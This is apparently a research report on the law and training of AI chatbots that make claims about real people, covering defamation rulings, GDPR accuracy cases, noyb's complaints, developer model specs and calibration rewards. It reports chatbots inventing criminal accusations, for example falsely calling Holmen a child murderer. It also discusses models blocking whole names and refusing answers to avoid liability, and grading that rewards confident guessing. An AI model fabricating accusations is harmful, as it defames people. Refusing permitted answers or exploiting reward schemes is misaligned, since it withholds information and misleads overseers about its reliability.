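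The Munich court has a point, because one reason to protect opinions is that people should be free to express what they believe, and nobody's freedom is at stake when a program produces a sentence about a publisher. But readers also have an interest in hearing well-supported assessments. A voter may want to know how likely the treasurer is to lose her post, and an estimate based on good evidence is useful whether or not anyone believes it. It is reasonable to demand better evidence from a model because no one holds the opinion it produces, but the evidence it gives should still count.

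### Disclaimers in court

A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false answer that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Adams, the evidence confirmed which warnings the journalist had seen, and a reasonable reader in those circumstances could not have believed the output. Walters also argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. This did not prove malice, because nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

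Google has cited *Walters* in Delaware, so far without success. Adams had no evidence of what warning Google had shown, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck alleges that Google designed its AI to defame him, and a warning about accidental errors may not answer a charge of deliberate falsehood. The warning may still help Google once the court has evidence about it.

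The Munich court was much less receptive when Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that casual readers may take a complete statement at face value, and that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. They added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

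These outcomes can be reconciled because the courts considered different readers and different remedies. In *Walters*, the reader was one journalist, and the court could examine exactly what that person knew, while the Munich judges considered anyone who might search for the publishers. An American claimant who wants damages must prove fault, and a warning can be evidence of good faith. A German injunction does not depend on fault and only stops a company from repeating a statement. So a developer should not count on a notice at the bottom of the screen, which lowers trust in every claim equally and does not mark the accusation itself.

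### What careful wording protects

Attributing an accusation to its source gives less legal protection than journalists' habits might suggest. In American and English law, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation is generally as liable as the person who made it. "A former colleague says Brennick steered the contract to her cousin" could therefore lead to a lawsuit even if the colleague did say it. The main exception covers fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, such as a court hearing. Its details vary from place to place, but it is a reason for a model to prefer the court list to the colleague's account.

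The exception no longer applies if the model changes what the proceedings established. Suppose prosecutors allege that Brennick failed to declare an interest, and a model writes, "A court found that Brennick failed to declare an interest." That sentence reports a judgment that doesn't exist, so it isn't an accurate report of the case. A link to the real court file will not restore the exception, and might help Brennick prove the mistake. A system should therefore check the verb as carefully as the name, since "alleged", "charged", "found" and "convicted" refer to different stages of a case.

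Labelling a statement as a prediction also doesn't correct a false premise. "Prosecutors have charged Brennick with fraud, so I predict that she will resign" labels the forecast and states its basis. But if prosecutors charged a different Oda Brennick, the sentence still makes a false accusation against the treasurer. Stating the basis exposes the error, which helps her correct it and also helps her sue.

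After *Milici*, a developer worried about liability might remove the grounds from every forecast, because a bare "Brennick will lose her post" offers nothing to disprove. That would make the forecast harder for readers to evaluate and for Brennick to contest. The doctrine of implied facts limits this tactic, since a damaging forecast without any explanation may imply undisclosed facts. But some incentive remains, particularly for a forecast as mild as this one.

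Defamation law is also a poor guide to which predictions a model should make. "This applicant will probably miss her rent" may well count as a protected prediction in New York, but it can still keep her from getting a home. Data-protection law governs whether she can demand access to such a prediction or have it corrected.

### Would liability make models too silent?

If every mistake about a person could lead to a lawsuit, developers might make their models refuse to discuss people. The U.S. Supreme Court has long taken this worry seriously in cases about the press. It introduced the actual malice rule because critics who had to guarantee every factual claim about officials would hold back true criticism too. It later required plaintiffs suing the media over matters of public concern to prove that the statements were false, and accepted that some false statements would therefore escape liability.

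A chatbot's developer may have a stronger incentive to stay silent than a newspaper, which needs stories about officials to attract readers. Suppose the developer earns one penny from an answer about Brennick, and a lawsuit would cost £200,000. Refusing to answer is cheaper whenever the chance of a lawsuit is greater than one in 20 million (£0.01 ÷ £200,000). This calculation leaves out the loss to a voter, who may not learn that prosecutors have charged the treasurer.

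In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was the name of an Australian mayor, whom an earlier version had falsely described as having been sentenced to prison. The block prevented false claims about the mayor, but it also prevented true ones and affected everyone else with the same name.

The strength of the argument depends on what developers would be liable for. If they had to pay for every false sentence, however careful they had been, it would often be sensible for their models to say nothing, but developers liable only for claims they could have checked could protect themselves by checking. The Munich judges thought checking was feasible because Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. They also saw less need to protect overviews than search itself, because links already make the internet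 usable. A model that had compared its draft with the sources would have dropped the subscription-trap claim and could still have reported the customers' complaints about service.

One possible compromise is to hold developers liable only after someone complains. The Munich court left open whether this would be enough, because the publishers had already complained. But an official with good lawyers could complain about a true answer, and a developer might delete it to avoid the expense of investigating. Private people without lawyers would be less likely to complain about false answers. Developers should therefore check the record when they receive a complaint, and keep the answer if the record supports it.

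The concern that liability will deter speech is a good reason to keep the actual malice rule for honest mistakes about officials, especially where a model has stated its evidence. It is a much weaker reason to excuse an invented criminal record, because readers lose no information when a model omits a conviction it cannot find in any source.

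## Data protection law and predictions about people

An applicant who loses a home because of a forecast about her rent may get more help from data protection law than from defamation law, because data protection law applies even when a statement does not harm her reputation. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version. Both put duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. They also let people see what a controller holds on them and have mistakes corrected. These rights work well for an address or a date of birth, but it is much harder to say what would count as a mistake in a prediction.

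### Opinions and forecasts as personal data

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times. In 2010 he asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it was not personal data, and the Irish data protection regulator agreed. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the script was personal data.

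EU law defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In Nowak, the Court of Justice read "any information" to include opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments on Nowak's exam answers were linked to him in all three ways, because they gave an opinion of his work, were written to record that opinion, and could affect his chances of entering the profession.

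A prediction easily passes the same test, so calling a sentence a prediction doesn't take it outside the law. "This applicant will probably miss her rent" is about her, serves to judge her and may lead a landlord to turn her down. *Nowak* concerned work that a candidate had already done, and the Court applied an older directive, but the GDPR defines personal data in almost the same words, and its definition of *profiling* expressly covers automated processing that predicts someone's behaviour or reliability.

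It is less clear whether invented statements are personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that a hallucination is personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. On that view, the GDPR would cover a bank robbery invented in a biography of Oda Brennick, but not the same robbery in a short story about her. It would presumably also cover a forecast in an ordinary answer, because readers would take it to be about the real Brennick.

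### Accuracy in law and accuracy in statistics

The *accuracy principle* in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data are inaccurate depends on what the controller uses them for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

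Lawyers and engineers use "accuracy" differently, and the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates the two meanings in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). In law, data are inaccurate if they are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". In engineering, *statistical accuracy* is how often a system's answers match the correct ones in a test. The ICO does not require AI systems to be right every time, because many of their outputs are meant as guesses about what may be true of someone now or in the future, not as facts. It therefore says organisations should record that these outputs are "statistically informed guesses rather than facts", along with which system produced them and where the data came from.

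The invented rent tool in Saltmere flagged 135 tenants, of whom 40 fell behind. If each flagged tenant's file reads "will fall behind on rent", 95 files contain a false statement. The wording "flagged by the rent tool; about 30% of flagged tenants fall behind" would be true in all 135 files. The tool's statistical accuracy is the same with either wording, but only the second satisfies the legal principle of accuracy.

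This advice is the closest most private companies come to having a duty to mark predictions. But it covers an organisation's records and does not directly address what a chatbot shows the public. *Generative AI third call for evidence*, which the ICO published in April 2024, addressed chatbots and proposed that a product's purpose determines how accurate its outputs must be. Under this proposal, a tool that suggests plots for video games may attach invented facts to real people, but a tool that summarises customers' complaints must describe the customers accurately. The more users rely on a model for information, the more accuracy matters. The ICO suggested that developers label outputs, provide confidence scores and study how people use their products. It also expected developers to know whether their training data contain facts, historical information, inferences, opinions or AI-generated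 statements about people.

The ICO's 2024 response to the consultation, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, left this position largely unchanged. Some respondents, including a large developer, had said they could not verify all the personal data in a training set. Developers also argued that the businesses and consumers who use a model are chiefly responsible for accurate outputs, since they choose the purpose. A financial firm thought developers were still primarily accountable. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, supported general information about reliability but opposed making deployers publish their application's statistical accuracy. A law firm raised the more serious worry that developers have less reason to make their models accurate if disclaimers are enough to comply.

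The ICO accepted that some personal data can't be checked against a reliable source. It also said it had received little evidence on whether its proposed technical measures work. That is a weakness in the advice, because readers in experiments have used some displays of uncertainty poorly.

According to separate ICO guidance on people's rights, errors in training data matter less than errors in a customer's file. A wrong address in a delivery record may cause a parcel to be lost, but in training data it is one point among many and barely affects the model's overall performance. This reasoning suits a model that learns general patterns better than it suits a chatbot. An error in the one newsletter that covers Brennick's career may make every answer about her false, even though it hardly changes the model's overall accuracy.

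The ICO's main guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so developers in the UK should check for a newer version. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its oversight of AI from 2021 to 2025. The report has sections on transparency, the right to object and automated decisions, among others, but no separate section on accuracy.

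### The duty on police to separate facts from assessments

Article 7 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) requires each member state to ensure that authorities such as the police distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. When an authority sends personal data to another, it should also add the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current the data are. The Council of Europe recommended a similar distinction for police files in 1987.

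According to the directive's preamble, the requirement of accuracy in court proceedings applies to the fact that a witness made a statement, not to the statement's content. This report treats reported claims in much the same way.

Article 7 applies, through the national laws that implement the directive, to police forces, prosecutors and other bodies that prevent, investigate or punish crime. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an equivalent rule. Neither rule applies to a chatbot's developer, a newspaper or a landlord.

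Little published evidence shows how well police follow Article 7, and its wording makes compliance hard to judge. "As far as possible" sets no measurable standard, and the article prescribes no format. It also has only two categories, facts and personal assessments, so an officer's conclusion that Brennick destroyed files and the same officer's forecast that she will destroy more would both be personal assessments. A risk score fits neither category well, since no person made the assessment, and an officer might wrongly file it under facts because a computer calculated it from arrest records. Europol, the EU's police agency, has more specific rules, which require a letter for the reliability of each source and a number for the information it supplied, much like the UK's 3×5×2 system.

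London's Metropolitan Police kept a database called the Gangs Matrix, which scored people's risk of involvement in gang violence. In 2018 the ICO found that the database did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that this confused the people who used it. The ICO was applying an earlier law, and Article 7 concerns a different distinction, but the case suggests that a rule about labelling records has little effect unless someone inspects them.

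### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tried to enforce the accuracy principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) reports that this was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for him. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had refused to correct the date because it could not, and had not disclosed what data the error came from. OpenAI said it could block information in response to certain prompts. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb objects that the false data would remain inside the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds as well as data it shows.

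In March 2025 noyb complained again, this time to the Norwegian regulator, about a far worse output. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the answer had his home town and number of sons right, which would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him. Holmen asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

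OpenAI said, in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. Even noyb accepts that the newer version stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The Decoder could not reproduce the output in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It also noted that without the full chat history, nobody could rule out that earlier prompts had influenced the answer. (According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off.)

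Both complaints have ended up in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU office. In Holmen's case, noyb had argued against this, saying that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and that the real decisions were made in the United States. The Irish regulator was nevertheless in charge of that case by June 2025, and in November 2026 noyb's log had no later entry and the complaint was still pending. The complaint about the birth date reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin in January 2025 and was still pending late that year, according to its log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

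A decision in either case would largely leave open how the law applies to predictions, because the disputed claims, about a birth date and a murder conviction, can be checked against official records. A regulator could rule for Holmen on every point without deciding whether "Holmen will probably commit a crime" would be inaccurate.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT that reported in May 2024. The task force accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train a model and not necessarily to supply accurate information, as the law firm William Fry explains. If only the company's purpose counted, a developer could lower the legal standard by describing its chatbot as a text generator. But the task force also took into account that users were likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, whether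 or not they were.

It therefore wanted OpenAI to tell users that the outputs are probabilistic and of limited reliability. *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes the report as saying that such measures help to prevent misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A warning would therefore not excuse OpenAI if its model gave Holmen's neighbours the false answer that he killed his children.

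### Correcting something that isn't false yet

The *Nowak* judgment gave people a right to see assessments of themselves but only a limited right to change them. Nowak could not use the right of correction to replace wrong exam answers with right ones, because the script was meant to show what he knew at the time, including his errors. The CJEU said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost part of one, or recorded comments that misstated the examiner's evaluation.

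The same reasoning can apply to a forecast. Suppose a screening company tells the landlord that the applicant has a 30% chance of falling behind on her rent within a year, and cites two missed payments. The right-hand column is a judgment about how a regulator would probably apply *Nowak*.

| Her objection | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The missed payments were someone else's. | The company must correct her record and calculate a new figure. |
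| Her previous landlord had agreed to late payment. | The company must complete the record. |
| The tool calculated 13%, and a clerk typed 30%. | The company must correct the figure. |
| The summary says that she "will" fall behind. | The company must change the wording, because it presents a guess as a fact. |
| The tool's estimate of 30% is too high. | She can add a statement, but can hardly prove the figure wrong. |
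| The year is over, and she paid every month. | The figure was not necessarily wrong, but it is out of date, and the company may have to erase it. |

In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, European regulators give the example of a local surgery whose computer system puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. According to the guidelines, this profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease, because it means only that the disease is more likely. The patient may still add a statement, for instance one based on a more advanced system that used more data.

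Showing that a probability is wrong usually takes evidence from a group of cases. If the company gives 1,000 applicants a 30% risk of falling behind and only 100 do, its figures are far too high, since about 300 should have. An applicant can't see the other 999 results. The right to correction belongs to individuals, but only the company, if anyone, has the evidence that a forecast is badly calibrated. A regulator with access to the company's test results could check the forecasts against them.

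Matsumi and Solove want the law to treat predictions separately from other inferences because a forecast is so hard to refute in advance. This is a good reason, though some inferences about the past are no easier to check. For example, perhaps nobody will ever prove whether Brennick knew that her cousin owned part of the firm. If someone predicts that she will resign by June, everyone can at least see in June whether she did.

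In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European case law gives people weak control over inferences about them. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, such as predictions that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference without proving it false.

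Under this proposal, the screening company would have to publish something like the tool's error rates and defend its use of old debts. The applicant could object that the tool had been tested only on tenants in another city. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may produce a new kind of inference in every conversation. Since a developer can't justify each sentence in advance, it could instead justify categories of inference and switch off any it can't defend, such as forecasts of whether a private person will commit a crime.

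Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius think existing law already reaches further. In their 2020 article *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (in Our Opinion)!*, they argue that the accuracy principle does and should apply to opinions. If they are right, a controller can't escape the principle by calling a claim a prediction, and part of the new right would be unnecessary. Their view is persuasive when a forecast rests on false data or a method that plainly doesn't work. It offers less to someone who believes a competent forecast is wrong about her, and Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for reasons would still add something in that case.

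### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR also limits what organisations may do with a prediction, whether or not it is accurate. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the decision.

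SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

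The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise the agency could say that it only calculates scores, and the bank could say that it doesn't know how they are calculated. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check for a phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

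The ruling would probably cover the screening company if landlords routinely reject anyone its tool flags. It is harder to apply when a landlord asks a chatbot for an opinion and then weighs the answer alongside references and a conversation. The chatbot's developer may not know that the question is about a tenancy. But the landlord is more likely to rely on the answer alone if it is only "she will miss her rent" than if it gives a probability and the reasons for it.

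### The EU's proposed amendments

These rules have not changed yet. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have narrowed the definition of personal data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Tomas Rudl explains that it would have taken some pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, outside the GDPR. The GDPR might then have stopped protecting a prediction stored under a customer number if the company holding it couldn't identify the customer.

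The member states pulled back from this. A compromise draft in early 2026 dropped the change to the definition of personal data and the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition, as White also reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

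The position would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data by letting them rely on their "legitimate interest" in doing so, though people could still object. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* calls this legal basis shaky. The European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can't begin until it does. Meanwhile, developers should assume that *Nowak*, the accuracy principle and the *SCHUFA* ruling still apply.

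### Credit reports and inferences in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but it has regulated credit reports since 1970. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, agencies that compile reports on people must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If the agency can't confirm a missed payment, a rejected applicant can therefore get it removed without proving that she paid.

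Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can obtain their credit scores and the main factors behind them, but their general right to see their files does not extend to "other risk scores or predictors". An applicant may therefore be able to correct every fact in her file without ever seeing the forecast a company drew from them. The Act also covers only companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports on them to others. A chatbot's developer would probably deny doing this, but a business that sold the same model as a tool for screening tenants would find that much harder to deny.

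California comes closer to the European approach. Its privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see such inferences even when the business made them itself from public records. The opinion's examples of inferences include "likely voter", which is a prediction. The opinion does not bind courts, and businesses may still protect trade secrets, such as the method behind an inference. The legislature later clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

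Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, but someone who objects to "likely voter" before an election has the same problem as the applicant with her 30%. The state's regulations allow a business to delete disputed information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the person. Deletion is often the better remedy for a disputed prediction about a private person, because nobody has to establish the right figure first. The rule would be a poor one for a well-supported forecast about an elected treasurer, who could use it to remove an assessment that voters have good reason to read.

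## Training models to mark what kind of claim they make

If a model writes "I predict" before a forecast about Oda Brennick, someone has either trained it to do so or told it to in the prompt. Training requires a target behavior, and two large developers have published theirs.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions that the company trains its models to follow. The October 2025 version lists several causes of uncertainty, including missing knowledge, matters that nobody can settle (such as private experiences) and "predictions of future states". The list therefore separates a forecast about Brennick's plans from a gap in the model's knowledge of her career, but the suggested wording is the same for both. When a guess may well be wrong, the model should use a phrase like "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless someone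 asks for them.

Two of OpenAI's examples come closer to marking the kind of claim being made. In the first, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should give the reasons that reports suggest, add its own guess with the word "might", and say that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI counts both an unhedged explanation and an answer that only calls everything speculation as violations. In the second, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive it. The model should reply that it can't predict this, and OpenAI treats "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a lie.

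These rules protect the user better than the person described. OpenAI tells its models to express more uncertainty when a wrong answer could hurt the user, which covers a landlord's losses but not those of the applicant he rejects. Elsewhere, though, it lists damaging falsehoods about a person among the errors to avoid. The rule on uncertainty is also only a "guideline", the lowest of five levels of authority, which users can override even implicitly. A landlord could switch it off by typing "yes or no, no caveats".

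OpenAI has revised the text twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly concerned teenagers. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when someone asks "Why did Brennick take the bribe?"

Anthropic relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's Claude models never to create false impressions, whether through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. A forecast that isn't marked as one arguably breaks that rule even if it comes true, because it implies grounds that the model didn't have. The honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not performative ones, such as those in a persuasive essay that a user requested.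 Answers that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy also count as dishonest.

Neither company's passages on uncertainty and honesty require models to show what kind of claim they are making about a person. A developer who wants such a rule could write: "State a claim about a real person without qualification only if you can name a source that states it. Otherwise, show whether you are reporting, inferring or predicting, and on what grounds."

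Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per part, so it provides little evidence about how the models handle forecasts about people.

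### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, so it can't teach the model to mark whether it is stating a fact about a person or predicting one. Later training has to teach this, but the usual grading discourages it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to Brennick having worked for Marlow Freight. Naming the firm scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model trained or selected on such scores learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why hallucinations persist through later training, and their analysis also covers models that reason at length or search the web.

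Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The last column below shows what a guess with a 60% chance of being right would earn.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 60% guess |
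|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, the model should therefore withhold the guess. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty included in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing. For accusations, a developer could set the threshold at 99%, which makes the penalty 99 points.

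The threshold teaches a model when to answer, but not how to mark the answer it gives. To teach that, the scoring also has to cover hedged answers. OpenAI's Model Spec includes them in its ranking of five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, so the developer has to choose the scores deliberately. If the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer has the highest expected score when it is more likely right than wrong, and not answering has the highest when it is more likely wrong. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead, hedging is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50% and 80%.

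In another stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they choose. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that the people making these comparisons tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. User feedback can also discourage caveats. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it cited user feedback and advertised fewer unnecessary caveats, though it also promised less "overly declarative phrasing". Readers notice a tiresome caveat at once, but they may never discover that a confident statement about a stranger was a guess.

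### Fine-tuning on marked answers

The simplest way to teach a model to mark its claims is *fine-tuning*, which here means training it further on example answers that mark their claims well. The examples should pair the same question with different evidence. In one, the prompt contains the meeting minutes, and the answer is "Brennick signed the contract." In another, it contains only a colleague's accusation, so the answer names the colleague as the source. In a third, there is no document, and the model says that it doesn't know. If the evidence never varied, the model could learn to attach "I predict" to certain topics, or to any sentence with "will" in it.

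The marking in a training example has to fit what the model has learned or can read in the prompt, even when the writer knows more. A writer who has the minutes can easily miss this and write "Brennick took office in March 2023", which is correct. But if the prompt doesn't include the minutes and the model never learned the date, the example trains it to state dates it doesn't know.

Band and colleagues worked around this problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They had a model write several answers to the same question, and a second model merge them into one answer that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it recurred. If seven of ten answers said Brennick worked at Marlow Freight, the merged answer might give a 70% chance that she did. Fine-tuning on merged answers teaches the model to express confidence this way in ordinary prose.

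Drafts can agree and still be wrong, so Band and colleagues added a stage of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simulated reader sees only the model's paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible answers to related questions. The paragraph scores well if those probabilities are accurate. The model is therefore rewarded for what its wording leads a reader to believe, which is close to the purpose of marking claims. The trained model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, was significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned only to be factual, at similar accuracy.

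### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues use a more direct reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence figure c, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pay y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignore c. Damani and colleagues pay

y − (c − y)²,

so they subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. Take an answer that is right 30% of the time.

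| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 | 0.09 |

Under the ordinary reward, both rows would average 0.30, so exaggeration would cost nothing.

When the model's stated confidence matches the chance that its answer is right, its average reward is the square of that chance. Better answers therefore still raise the reward. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36. Some other penalties would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an accurate confidence of 30% would average about −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues tested their reward on factual and mathematical questions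 and found that it made calibration much better with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

The reward has a drawback for claims about people. A square is never negative, so if silence scores zero, the model gains a little from any guess, including 0.01 for a 10% guess that Brennick takes bribes. A developer could subtract a fixed penalty for every accusation. With a penalty of 0.81, an accusation raises the model's score only if it is more than 90% likely to be true, because 0.9² is 0.81. This adds the threshold of Kalai and colleagues to the calibration reward, but the combination would need testing in practice.

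### Learning from resolved questions

The same reward works for predictions once their outcomes are known. The developer collects questions that were resolved after the model's training data ended. For each question, the model gets documents from before the event and gives a probability, which a program scores against what happened. The documents have to come from a stored collection with reliable dates, because a live web search would reveal the answer.

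In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, from the end of 2025, Chandak, Goel and colleagues automatically generated forecasting questions from daily news. Their eight-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at predicting later events. Its improvement in calibration also carried over to standard tests unrelated to forecasting.

A single outcome provides a weak training signal, however. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% will score better than the correct forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. The correct forecast scores better only on average, by 0.01 points per question, and it takes more than 300 questions to distinguish that lead clearly from chance. There may be enough similar questions about public officials, such as whether treasurers sought a second term. A developer would struggle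 to collect as many about private people without building files on them, which data protection law restricts.

News also misrepresents how often things happen to people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 treasurers resign in a year, and newspapers cover all 50 resignations but only 100 of the 950 treasurers who stayed. A third of the treasurers in the news resigned, although the true rate is 5%, and a model trained on questions about them would predict far too many resignations. The developer can avoid this by starting from a list of treasurers and looking up what each one did.

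When a model is trained on past questions, nobody saw its forecasts beforehand, so they cannot have influenced the outcomes as published forecasts can, and the Brier score still rewards honesty. This is no longer guaranteed once the product is on sale, because people can then see its forecasts and act on them.

### Claims that never resolve

Some claims, such as those about a person's motives, may never have an outcome for a program to score, so training needs another signal.

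A developer can often score a model's inferences the same way as old forecasts, by hiding a document that contains the answer. If the minutes of a meeting record who proposed a contract, the developer can remove that page, ask the model who probably proposed it, and score the answer against the page. This method only covers facts that somebody wrote down, which rarely include motives.

Checking a model's estimates for logical consistency provides a weaker signal, because they can be consistent and still be wrong about Brennick. For example, the chance that a court convicts her and she loses her post can't be greater than the chance that she loses her post, and a program can penalise a model whose estimates break this rule.

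A grader can also check the grounds for a claim. If an answer says that Brennick probably knew about her cousin's share because she attended a meeting, the grader can check the minutes to see whether she attended. Whether her attendance justifies "probably" is a matter of judgment, and graders may disagree. When there are no grounds to check, as with most claims about motive, training should reward the model for giving the person's own stated reason or leaving the motive out. Rewarding the model for matching its wording to its internal confidence would only train it to report accurately how sure it is, even when its reasons are poor.

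### Grading kind and degree separately

A calibration reward does little to discourage unmarked forecasts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Brennick will stand again, and the model writes flatly that she will. If the grader treats this as 100% confidence, the average Brier score is 0.20, only 0.04 worse than the 0.16 for stating 80%. At a true chance of 95%, the difference falls to 0.0025, so the reward gives the model almost no incentive to write "I predict", although the claim is still a forecast. Training therefore needs a separate grade for whether the model marks the kind of claim it is making.

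In one possible design, a program first splits the model's answer into claims. A grader with access to the documents then decides what kind of claim each one is and checks whether the wording makes that clear. A separate program scores the model's stated confidence when there is something to score it against.

| Kind of claim | What the wording must show | What the confidence is scored against |
|---|---|---|
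| Established fact | Nothing extra, if a source states it | Whether it is true |
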